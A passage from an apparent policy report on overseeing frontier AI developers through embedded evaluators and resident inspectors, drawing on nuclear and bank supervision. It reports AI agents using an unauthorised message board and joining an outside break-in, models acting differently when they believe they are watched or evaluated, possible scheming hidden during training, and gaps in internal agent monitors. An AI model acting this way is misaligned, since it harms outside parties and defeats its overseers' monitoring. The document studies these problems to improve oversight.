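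The third step protects reports that are almost always empty but would reveal a serious problem if they weren't. Developer A's count of successful outside connections should be zero every week, and after two years an official may be tired of reading it. But it is still the quickest way to find out that the central claim of the safety case has become false. The regulator could probably drop a monthly table of how many customers opened the user manual.

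## Putting inspectors and evaluators inside the company

Reports, notices and data feeds contain only what a developer has recorded and passed on. Someone working inside the company, either a public inspector or an embedded evaluator, can also find problems that nobody recorded. A *public inspector* is an official with legal powers, like the inspectors the US government stations at nuclear plants. An *embedded evaluator* is an independent assessor with nearly the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee. Frontier AI developers have so far admitted embedded evaluators, but only by invitation.

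### What a desk in the building adds

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for such placements. It argues that evaluators should test the systems a developer actually uses. A developer can build a copy of its monitoring software for outsiders to test over the internet, but they can't easily tell whether the copy matches the original, which engineers may change every week. An evaluator from METR worked inside Anthropic in March 2026, and METR described one of the flaws found during that work as "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

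Working on site can also be safer for the developer, because an evaluator who uses a company laptop in a company office does not need to take anything off site. Remote testing may involve sending login details and sensitive files to an organisation with weaker security. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but the theft of a key to an unreleased model could have done real damage.

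The evaluator can also talk to the people who run the systems. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). In his view, an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. An engineer can explain in five minutes which documents are out of date.

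Staff may, however, become more guarded around an evaluator, or move awkward conversations to channels the evaluator can't see. The models may also behave differently. In August, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that frontier models answered more cautiously when they believed they were talking to employees of an AI company. The effect was small on average, but an evaluator who tests a model from an employee's account may get a slightly flattering result, and should repeat some of the tests from an ordinary customer's account.

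### Resident inspectors and bank examination teams

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s. Each plant has at least two, according to Charnock and colleagues, which makes more than 100 for the country's 54 plants. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70, requires the operator to provide an office and give the inspectors the same immediate access as regular employees, once they have passed the usual security and radiation checks. The operator's staff are not allowed to warn one another that an inspector is coming.

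A resident inspector typically starts the day in the control room, reading the logs and asking the operators about anything unusual. The inspector then attends the plant's morning meeting and reviews the faults staff have reported since the previous day. The inspector spends much of the remaining time walking through the plant and watching tests and repairs, to see whether workers follow the written procedures. Specialists visit to cover subjects such as radiation protection in more depth. The NRC moves residents to another site after at most seven years, because inspectors may become lenient with people they have known for a long time.

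The operator's licensed staff run the reactor, not the resident inspectors. An inspector who sees a worker about to open the wrong valve can speak up, but the staff decide what to do. An inspector who disagrees with their decision takes the matter to the NRC, which can cite the operator for a violation or issue an order.

American bank examiners have a similar position. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the agency Hsu headed, keeps a continuous on-site presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Federal law lets its examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They mostly check how the bank manages risk. For example, an examiner can object that the bank has not justified its limit on lending to property developers, but does not approve or refuse individual loans. The agency normally rotates the lead examiner about every five years.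 Some senior examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised.

An inspector at an AI company would learn much less by walking round the building. The inspector could send a harmless trial task through the live monitoring system and see whether an alert reaches the right person, which is the nearest equivalent to watching a pump test. Inspectors could do much of this work from another office, and British bank supervisors generally work without desks in the banks. The right to look at any time, and officials who know one developer well, probably matter more than where those officials sit. Being on site is most useful for examining material that a developer has good reason not to send out, such as training code or security details.

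Nuclear inspectors can also rely on broad agreement among engineers about how a reactor can fail and how to measure the risk. AI inspectors would lack that agreement, so a resident at a frontier developer would often have to work out what to test, which is closer to research than to inspection. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs somebody to match every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it does not understand. Two residents could not cover every role, so they would need to call on specialists, as the NRC's residents do.

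### What residents would cost

With five developers to oversee, Developer A's regulator has 815 working days a year left after its routine work. Suppose it places two residents at each developer. Each pair works 400 days a year, and perhaps half of that replaces work the team would have done anyway, such as meetings and reviews of changes. The residents therefore require an extra 200 days per developer, or 1,000 days for all five. To staff these placements and still carry out two large examinations a year, the regulator needs 3,905 days (2,185 for routine work, 1,000 for residents and 720 for examinations), or about 20 people instead of 15. Developer A would also have to vet the residents, give them laptops and appoint somebody to answer their questions.

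Developer A's coding assistant, which has no internet connection and serves only banks, probably doesn't justify placing inspectors inside the company. Occasional visits would be enough to check the three claims in its safety case. That would change if Developer A began using a stronger, unreleased model to run its own experiments. That model could do serious damage before any customer saw it, its permissions might change from one day to the next, and most of the evidence would be inside the company.

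### The first assessments inside AI companies

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer at Anthropic in March 2026. It carried out the second with Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, at OpenAI in July and August, after the Hugging Face break-in. Charnock and colleagues describe both assessments, and Wijk and colleagues give their own account of the second.

| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July and August 2026 |
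|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One, from METR | Two from METR and one from Redwood Research |
| Time on site | Three weeks | Six days over three visits |
| Subject | Some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside the company | What the agents did during the break-in, and why |
| Access | Direct testing of live monitors | About 1,300 agent transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries and conversations with nine researchers |
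| Main findings | Several unknown weaknesses, both in which activity the monitors covered and in how reliably they recognised harm | About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack |
| Main limits | A one-off; METR's account mentions no test of how staff handled alerts | No direct access to infrastructure or to the main model involved |

Within 24 hours, Anthropic repaired one of the gaps METR found. The company's own engineers had been working with the same system and had missed the problem, which is good evidence that an outsider can help. It is weaker evidence that the outsider had to be in the building, since nobody ran a remote assessment for comparison.

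The OpenAI assessment shows how much depends on who selects the evidence. OpenAI planned a two-day visit and at first provided about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. That search could easily have missed agents that used the message board without attacking anyone. After the evaluators raised the limitations of their data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the earlier set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The evaluators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing. Officials could use the same check whenever a developer chooses the records they see.

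Three people could not read all this in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. Wijk and colleagues warn that these agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were studying. The agents doing the analysis were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The evaluators noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident that they would have noticed any. A regulator that expects to investigate incidents of this size should arrange in advance to use a model that was not involved, preferably from another developer.

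The evaluators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, their reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances and how training had produced their behaviour. A regulator would most need answers to those two questions before letting similar tests resume.

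In a third exercise in October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. All three exercises were short and involved METR, so they provide little evidence of how well a permanent team would perform or whether other evaluators would do as well.

### Seven design questions

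Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, on what terms, what they publish, and who hears about serious concerns. Evaluators and companies already disagree about most of these questions.

Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators examine, at a minimum, how well the developer monitors its internal agents, what those agents are able and allowed to do, and whether the models behave as intended. Company-wide figures are a poor substitute for these checks. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic, but the missed traffic included some of the most dangerous work in the company. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

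Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, would extend the third subject to all of training. It argues that testing the finished model is not enough, because a model may show signs of scheming halfway through training and hide them by the end. Evaluators would therefore examine saved intermediate versions, the tasks and rewards used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Charnock and colleagues cite the example of OpenAI's o3 model, which mentioned in 2% of cases early in a stage of training that it might be under evaluation, and in more than 20% later. Apollo Research intends to sell or carry out such assessments, so it has an interest in the idea, but the o3 figures support the argument.

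Inspecting a training process would expose some of a developer's most valuable secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest starting with tests that evaluators write and the developer runs on intermediate versions of its model. These tests would not delay a release, but the developer would control them, so evaluators would later need to run some directly.

Under the proposal, evaluators would get the same access to information as the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. The developer would grant further requests by default and explain any refusal. Anthropic's terms for METR come close to this. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's staff have roughly the same access as the company's risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

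Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to measure whether a new architecture makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. The last exception could make this difficult for METR, because it wouldn't know what had changed. Excluding customer data is easier to defend on privacy grounds, but it limits what evaluators can learn about how models behave in public use. A developer could partly solve this by letting evaluators study transcripts with identifying details removed.

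Access to staff also depends on whether they feel free to talk. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews. Encouragement may have little effect if employees expect to suffer for speaking, a fear that two researchers dismissed by OpenAI have described.

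Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators be present continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes. Where that is not yet possible, they would accept regular reviews that last as long as evaluators need to answer their questions. Short visits can easily miss fast-moving problems. If evaluators visit for one week every 90 days, an incident that lasts five days has only about a one-in-eight chance of overlapping with a visit. The most intense part of the OpenAI incident lasted about five days. A permanent evaluator could still have missed it, as OpenAI's own staff did, but would have been there to ask about the June alert.

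Unannounced visits are common in food safety and medicine manufacturing, because a company that knows the date can fix or hide problems beforehand. They are awkward at an AI developer, which has to vet visitors and prepare their equipment. An evaluator based permanently at the company can get the same benefit more easily by inspecting a randomly chosen system on a randomly chosen day. Developer A's authorisation could copy the nuclear rule and forbid staff to warn the team being inspected.

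The terms of an assessment have to protect the developer's secrets as well as the evaluator's independence. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described two measures under discussion to stop leaks. Company employees would observe evaluators as they worked, and evaluators embedded at one developer could not work at another at the same time. Having an employee observe a private interview would defeat its purpose. The second measure is more reasonable, but few people are qualified to do the work, and an evaluator who has seen only one company can't tell whether its problems are unusual.

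Apollo Research's general norms offer less restrictive protection. Apollo shares sensitive information with as few people as is practical and keeps anyone with a financial interest in a developer out of that developer's evaluation. An evaluator can limit who holds the information without narrowing what the assessment covers. Charnock and colleagues would also have evaluators wait before joining a competitor, and have the developer promise not to sue over testing within the agreed scope.

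Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and do not depend on it financially or operationally. It is unclear how Accenture meets these terms. Its AI business, Faculty, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

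### What evaluators may publish

The most difficult issue has been what evaluators may publish. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have editorial independence. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve whole reports.

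Anthropic's announcement on October 15 divided evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic may redact parts of their reports. METR is in the highest tier, with employee-like access and publication rights similar to the middle tier's. It can object publicly to a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

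Charnock and colleagues recommend something close to this, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Redactions would be narrow and would never remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The evaluator would also tell readers whether the redacted material affects the conclusions.

The first major test came three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states in its opening summary that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the assessment, which covered much more than the categories it had described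 in October.

Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, because publishing methods that speed up AI research could increase the danger METR was investigating. But METR found much of the redacted evidence open to several interpretations, and readers have to trust its judgement where a second opinion would be most useful. A regulator with the right to see the unredacted version could provide that opinion without publishing the redacted material.

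### When the company disagrees

An embedded evaluator's report does little good if nobody at the company has to act on it. Charnock and colleagues recommend sending findings to a named senior employee who is accountable for the response, and taking serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body. In exceptional cases, the evaluator could write to a government agency. METR's public account of its March assessment describes no formal arrangement of this kind. The apparent lack of one did no visible harm because Anthropic acted quickly, but METR would have had few options if it hadn't.

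A public inspector has more options:

| If the company... | An invited evaluator can... | A public inspector with legal powers can... |
|---|---|---|
| withholds a document | ask why, and report the refusal | demand it, and treat a refusal as a breach |
| disputes a finding | publish both views | record the finding and let the company appeal |
| calls the evidence confidential | tell readers that something is missing | read it, but perhaps not publish it |
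| leaves a weakness unrepaired | go to the board, if the agreement allows it | ask the regulator to order a repair |
| wants the person to leave | object publicly, but not stay | stay for as long as the regulator decides |

The evaluator influences the company mainly through publicity. A company that has promised openness will not want METR to announce that it has lost access. This works only while the company cares about its reputation and the agreement lets the evaluator speak publicly. Charnock and colleagues discuss a clause that would let a company block the findings and publish only the purpose and dates of the assessment. The clause might persuade a reluctant developer to take part, but Charnock and colleagues ultimately want guarantees against blocking, because a bare statement that an assessment took place can sound like approval.

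Public inspectors also have disadvantages. American law keeps bank examination reports confidential, so the public may learn less from an examiner with full access than from METR with partial access. Governments would also struggle to hire people with METR's technical skills. A sensible authorisation would therefore use both public inspectors and independent evaluators. Developer A could host an independent evaluator who publishes a report every three months. The regulator would receive the full text, approve the choice of evaluator and keep the right to send its own officials. Requiring this approval would also address the concern, raised by experts quoted by Reuters, that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

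Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may be less willing to admit evaluators who can report them to the government. This objection is strong while participation is voluntary, but weaker once access is a condition of authorisation, because a developer that refused access would lose its authorisation. Staff at Developer A might still speak less openly with evaluators, so the agreement should state which findings go to the regulator immediately and which can wait for the quarterly report.

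### Placements by December 2026

Anthropic has gone furthest in putting outside evaluators inside the company. In September, Amodei (2026) committed it to giving them ongoing, employee-like access in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, citing bank supervisors as a precedent. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the training process. By October 15, six METR employees had desks, company laptops and access to internal systems.

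Anthropic's other arrangements are at an earlier stage. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and has been reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic named Faculty in September, before the two had settled what Faculty's evaluators could see and how they would report. Anthropic was also in early discussions with Hugging Face and several other organisations.

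OpenAI has allowed two short assessments and promised a permanent arrangement. In October it said it was "actively finalizing contracts with third-party safety assessors" and would announce details in the following weeks, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for embedded assessments without committing to host one.

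None of these placements gives a government official a desk at the company or a legal right to enter. The White House accord sets a December 31 deadline for hiring external auditors, which may produce more contracts, but it does not require companies to give auditors the access an employee would have. A company could probably meet the deadline with an arrangement like Anthropic's lowest tier, in which the evaluator sees a narrow part of the business and needs permission to publish.

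## Telling oversight from micromanagement

Anyone who inspects a company from the inside will see things they would have done differently, and most of these are for the company to decide. Officials therefore need a way to judge which concerns justify intervening and how far to go.

### Four questions about any intervention

Before officials ask Developer A to change something, they could answer four questions in writing:

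1. Which claim in the safety case, or which condition of the authorisation, does the intervention protect?
2. Does it state a result that Developer A must achieve, or does it dictate a method?
3. Who will answer for it if the change goes wrong?
4. Could Developer A deal with the concern in another way?

Suppose an inspector finds Developer A's test records untidy and wants the company to buy different database software. The request fails at the first question, because none of the company's claims depends on which database it uses. But if the records are so untidy that nobody can find last month's filter tests, a claim is affected, because the 99% figure depends on those tests. The inspector can then require Developer A to produce any test result within a day and leave the choice of software to the company.

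The second question is whether the regulator is setting a performance standard or a design standard. Tarullo, a former governor of the US Federal Reserve, argues in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that bank supervisors should not impose design standards on how a bank governs itself or manages risk. Examiners are tempted to hold every bank to a notional best practice, which frustrates banks whose own procedures control the risk just as well and suit them better.

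A required result can also be too vague to help. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" as an example of a high-level principle. Developer A could not tell from those words when it had complied. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) sets a better standard for Federal Reserve examiners, who must describe a problem so specifically that a typical bank employee knows what is wrong and what the bank would look like without the problem.

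The third question keeps responsibility clear. An official who dictates a method should sign the order and record its expected effect and a review date. The fourth question protects Developer A from an official's personal preferences. The company could have a few days to propose an alternative. In an emergency, it could comply first and propose one afterwards.

### One concern in three forms

Suppose the share of the assistant's code that the banks' programmers approve in under a minute rises to 8% in a month, above the 5% threshold in Developer A's monitoring plan. That casts doubt on the claim that they read the code before running it. The regulator could put its concern in three forms:

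| Form | What the regulator asks for | When it is justified | Who answers for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | An explanation of why the share rose, and at which banks | The cause is unclear and a few days' wait is safe | Developer A |
| Required result | Proof within 30 days that programmers at every bank catch at least 90% of serious errors | The claim has weakened, and officials can measure whether it holds again | Developer A |
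| Ordered method | An approval button that stays disabled for the first 60 seconds | Officials cannot measure the result in time, or the company's own remedies have failed | The regulator for the choice of method, Developer A for carrying it out |

The regulator should normally ask the question first, which takes only as long as writing a letter. Developer A might reply that one new bank accounts for a tenth of all approvals, and that the bank's programmers make 53% of their approvals in under a minute. At the other banks the share is still 3%, which gives 8% overall (0.1 × 53 + 0.9 × 3 = 8). Developer A can then suspend that bank's access or insist that it adopt a proper review procedure.

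The ordered method would probably do the least good, although it looks the most decisive. With the button disabled for 60 seconds, the share of code approved in under a minute would fall to zero whether or not anyone read the code, so the order would make that share useless as a safety indicator. If the regulator instead required a share below 5%, Developer A could meet the target by disabling the button in the same way. The required result in the table therefore concerns errors caught instead of time spent. Developer A could measure it by placing known errors in harmless code and counting how many the programmers notice.

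Juneja and Sane (2026), in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, recommend similar probes for banks that use AI. For example, a bank can submit two loan applications that differ only in details hinting at the applicant's race or gender, and see whether its system treats them differently. Juneja and Sane also doubt that human approval means much on its own, and think that a reviewer who approves a thousand recommendations a day is not overseeing the model.

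### When a prescribed method is right

Requiring outcomes is the sensible default, according to Juneja and Sane, because firms can look for the cheapest way to comply and the regulator need not understand the business better than the firms do. But this works only if officials can observe and measure the outcome and attribute it to the firm, and if somebody can reverse the harm or compensate for it. Where one of these conditions fails, the regulator has a reason to prescribe a method.

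Developer A's authorisation bans browser and network tools outright. The company might offer to install a browser and monitor it closely instead, but if the assistant attacked an outside computer, the company might learn of the attack only after it had succeeded. That risk justifies the ban. Automatic cut-offs are justified for the same reason when a system can do damage faster than people can react.

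A regulator may also have to prescribe methods when the danger comes from many companies doing the same thing. Juneja and Sane describe a ransomware attack on a technology provider in India that cut roughly three hundred banks off the payments network. Each bank had reasonable grounds for using that provider, and none could see the combined risk. If every frontier developer monitored its agents with the same model, one blind spot could affect them all, and only an official who could see how several companies monitored their agents could require some variety.

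The third case is measurement, because officials cannot compare developers that test their filters in different ways. Juneja and Sane suggest that regulators consider a common minimum standard for records, so that a firm can tell which version of a system made a decision, what information it had and whether a person overruled it. Such a standard prescribes a method, but it lets the regulator prescribe less elsewhere, because officials can see outcomes they would otherwise have to infer from procedures.

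Asking for more documents is a poor substitute. Juneja and Sane expect banks facing such demands to choose AI models that are easy to document over those that work best, or to delay using AI. Their proposal suits lending, where a bank can count approvals and switch back to an older model the same day. A developer that lost control of a frontier model might not be able to switch back, so regulators will probably need to prescribe more methods for frontier AI than for lending.

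The right balance may also change with time. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles and close oversight, then moving towards specific rules. They assume that the risks are poorly understood, that many safety practices are new and that developers are best placed to improve them. An order that requires one technique in 2026 could therefore stop a developer from adopting a better one in 2027, unless the order expires or lets the developer substitute something at least as good.

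### Checking the developer's own risk management

A regulator can also require a firm to have its own system for finding and controlling risks, and then check that system. Coglianese and Lazer called this *management-based regulation* in 2003. Under such a rule, Developer A would write its own procedure for assessing new uses of the assistant. Officials would check that the procedure was sound and that staff followed it, but would not decide on each new use. The approach suits an industry where companies differ and know more than the state does. The safety frameworks that California requires partly take this approach.

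The Federal Reserve has recently gone further in relying on banks' own checks. When a bank says it has repaired a problem, Guynn and Williams tell examiners to assess the work of the bank's internal auditors and accept it if it is satisfactory. Examiners repeat the checks only if the bank has no internal audit, the auditors have not confirmed the repair, or supervisors have judged the audit function ineffective. Examiners must also close the matter as soon as the repair is complete, without testing whether it lasts, though they can open a new matter if it doesn't.

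An AI regulator could adopt the first part of this more safely than the second. A repaired filter may stop working a week later because attackers have found another way around it. Officials could still close the finding promptly, as long as the weekly tests continued.

The weakness of management-based regulation is that a company's risk management may be well documented but fail in practice. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank that failed in March 2023, used models to estimate how it would cope with withdrawals and changing interest rates. Tarullo recounts that when the models gave unfavourable results, the bank changed their assumptions instead of its business. Its supervisors did not take quick, tough action. They focused almost entirely on the bank's process for managing the risk of a cash shortage and paid little attention to how large the shortage might be. The people who signed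 the Nimrod's safety case made a similar mistake.

Officials can guard against this by tracing a few decisions from the minutes through to the system. At Developer A, they might pick five decisions by the company's risk committee, read the evidence the members had, check whether engineers carried out each decision, and repeat one of the tests. Juneja and Sane want examiners to ask to see how the system behaves instead of asking for a validation report. Officials may find that a committee with perfect minutes approved a test that no longer resembles real use.

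### Discretion and the rule of law

Because officials cannot do this work from a fixed list of rules, Wills wants supervisors of frontier developers to have discretion. Supervisors could adapt their oversight as they learned, without waiting for new regulations, and settle small concerns with informal guidance.

Banking illustrates why rules alone are not enough. International rules once required banks to hold capital against credit lines longer than a year but not against shorter ones. Tarullo reports that banks responded by arranging a large share of their credit lines for just under a year. These were riskier than the mix of short and long credit lines that regulators presumably had in mind, but every bank complied with the rule. An AI developer could similarly train a model with slightly less computing power than a legal threshold. An official with inside access could notice this but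 would need some discretion to respond.

The objection to discretion is that it conflicts with the rule of law. People should be able to find out in advance what the law requires, and officials should treat similar cases alike. Wills concedes that supervisors may make arbitrary or biased decisions. One developer might receive a polite question while another with the same 8% figure is threatened with suspension, only because different officials handled their cases.

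Discretion can also conceal leniency. The heads of an agency can tell staff to enforce a rule less strictly without the public consultation that changing the rule would require. Tarullo calls this a kind of stealth deregulation. The public, as well as companies, can therefore raise the rule-of-law objection, because it also has an interest in knowing what standard officials apply.

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills accepts that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the objective, where the objective outweighs the risks of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could actually work. Wills concludes that frontier AI meets these conditions. The first is the hardest to establish because governments have barely tried other kinds of regulation. The uncertainty that discretion creates is easier to defend for frontier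 developers than for small firms. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can cope with it, which seems reasonable because these companies can afford many lawyers.

Congress has never specified how safe banks should be, but capital and liquidity rules now imply a level of safety. In Tarullo's view, supervisors should stop banks from undermining that level but should not quietly raise the requirements. Developer A's authorisation likewise allows the filter to miss up to 1% of attempts. An official who comes to believe that only 0.5% is acceptable should propose an amendment and give reasons. Sending the company questions until it gave in would be an abuse of discretion. Written answers to the four questions would also let a second official, or a court, compare cases.

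### Evidence on the intensity of supervision

It is hard to measure whether closer supervision works, because examiners spend the most time on banks that already worry them. A simple comparison could therefore make close supervision look harmful. Tarullo discusses several studies of broad samples of banks, including Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), and concludes that together they suggest supervision has made banking safer. Their results vary, partly because the researchers asked different questions. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) used a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control take the place of a deliberate trial, and found that examining banks on site makes supervision more effective.

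Strict supervision also has drawbacks. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026) summarises research on its benefits and drawbacks, in slides for a conference held with the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks. Stricter supervisors close more failing banks and close them sooner. Early intervention lowers the deposit insurer's costs, but it can also reduce lending. The equivalent drawback in AI would be useful products that arrive late or not at all.

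Research also supports the use of judgement. Seru (2026), in *The Hidden Risks of Simplifying US Bank Supervision*, reports that examiners' opinions of a bank's management help predict later declines in its earnings and asset quality, which balance-sheet figures often miss. But Beyhaghi and colleagues, whom Tarullo quotes, found that examiners were stricter after periods of financial stress and more permissive during expansions. An AI regulator might similarly become more permissive after a few quiet years, while models were becoming more capable.

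These findings apply only partly to AI. Researchers can compare the recorded losses and failures of many banks over decades, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. The banking research gives some reason to think that officials inside a developer would learn things that are not in its published figures. A government cannot work out from that research how many officials to send or how demanding they should be.

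### The dispute over American bank supervision

American regulators are now arguing about the same boundary between oversight and micromanagement. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve published new principles under which examiners should concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and documents. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, described this as "sharpening" the focus of supervision, not narrowing it (Federal Reserve, 2025). Trade groups praised the principles, while Bowman's predecessor, Michael Barr, criticised them (Sweet, 2025).

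An updated version followed in April 2026. Examiners can send a bank a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand to correct something. Under the new test, they can send one over a threat to the bank's soundness only if the problem, left uncorrected, would create "a significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's finances, or has already caused such harm. They can mention smaller problems as observations, which the bank may ignore. The guidance also limits reviews that compare several banks, and says examiners should judge each bank against supervisors' expectations, not against its best competitors.

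In February, Federal Reserve examiners also began reviewing outstanding warnings to drop or downgrade any that did not fit the new approach, according to Bloomberg's *Federal Reserve to Drop Some Prior Demands on Banks to Fix Flaws*. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted a similar rule in August, which took effect on November 2.

The two agencies' rule still lets examiners issue a formal demand for any violation of banking law, however small. Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Redefine "Unsafe Or Unsound Practices"* points out that examiners may use this route for weaknesses they used to describe as poor risk management. If they do, the reform will only relabel some objections.

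There is a good argument that bank examiners had dwelt too much on process. In testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), a representative of the large banks' trade association said that examiners had thousands of pages of procedures to follow. The best evidence from the Fed's Bowman is that supervisors sent Silicon Valley Bank 54 formal demands between 2019 and its failure, and none addressed the interest-rate and liquidity risks central to it, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*.

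Tarullo opposes the reform but explains how this could happen. Agency leaders identify a new danger and add it to a list of priorities, which examiners come to use as a checklist. Examiners who work through the list have a defence if the bank later fails, while those who neglect it to pursue an unusual worry risk a rebuke. As the list grows, they also have less time for unusual worries. Examiners may also raise trivial objections under a listed heading to show their superiors that they are working. The same team can therefore bother a bank unnecessarily and still miss the danger that causes it to fail.

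Tarullo nevertheless calls it "badly misguided" to address only material financial risks, because a bank's capital may look adequate while the judgements behind the figures are getting worse. Under the Federal Reserve's revised ratings, a large bank can count as well managed even if examiners find its governance and controls deficient. Outsiders also cannot tell what officials now treat as mere process, which might include checking the models banks use to work out how much capital they need.

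Seru takes a similar position but accepts much of the case for reform. The American rating system for banks is decades old, examiners often apply it uniformly to very different banks, and small banks bear heavy fixed costs. But Seru argues that modernising supervision should not mean reducing it to figures. Many banks still carry losses from higher interest rates that do not appear in their accounts, so this is a bad time to discount examiners' judgement of how managers will behave under pressure.

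### What Silicon Valley Bank shows

Both sides use SVB as evidence. The bank had quadrupled in size within a few years, and 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry. It had invested much of this money in long-dated bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, and it had no chief risk officer for most of its last year. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion. The bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day, and regulators closed it.

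Supervisors had 31 open findings against SVB when it failed, about three times as many as for its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. The first official review, by the Federal Reserve (2023) under Barr, blamed the bank's managers and directors but also found that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

A second review, by the consulting firm Starling, produced preliminary findings in September 2026. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that staff knew, or should have known, about the main weaknesses by March 2022. Starling attributed the delay partly to unclear authority and partly to a culture in which some staff thought it safer to wait until they were certain. Unlike the first review, it did not blame the 2018 loosening of bank rules for the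 delays. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the review appeared to "rewrite history", and had earlier questioned Starling's connections to Randal Quarles, who led supervision at the Federal Reserve until October 2021. The preliminary report mostly reassesses three earlier government reviews (Campbell, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, 2026), so it is not yet a strong reason to overturn them.

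The reformers are right that one question about money would have been more useful than many about procedure. SVB's bonds had an average duration of 6.2 years, so each percentage-point rise in long-term interest rates would cut their value by roughly 6.2%, and a three-point rise would cut it by about 19%. In early 2022, an examiner could have asked the bank for this figure, and then how it would repay uninsured depositors if they left. The answers would have revealed the danger without the examiner telling the bank what to do.

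It is less clear that the new test would have led to earlier action. At the end of 2022, SVB reported $15 billion of equity, but at market prices its equity was minus $3 billion, according to Tarullo. That would easily have counted as significant harm under the April guidance, but the bank failed ten weeks later. In March 2022, before most of the rise in interest rates, an examiner would have needed evidence that such a loss was plausible. The lack of a chief risk officer would have been even harder to express as a probability of financial harm. Examiners might have been able to record the vacancy only as an observation, although Seru's research suggests that weak management is often an early warning.

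A test of this kind would suit frontier AI even less. When OpenAI staff first saw agents exchanging messages without permission in late May, nobody could have sensibly estimated the probability of a break-in at another company. An AI regulator should be able to ask questions on very little evidence, though it could reasonably require strong evidence before ordering a change.

### Signs of too much and too little oversight

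Companies complain when officials go too far, but nobody complains about a weakness that officials have missed. As Tarullo points out, the public learns of lax supervision late, usually after a bank has failed. A regulator that judged itself by complaints would keep relaxing its oversight until something went wrong, so it needs to look for signs of laxity as well as overreach.

Oversight of Developer A has probably become too intrusive if:

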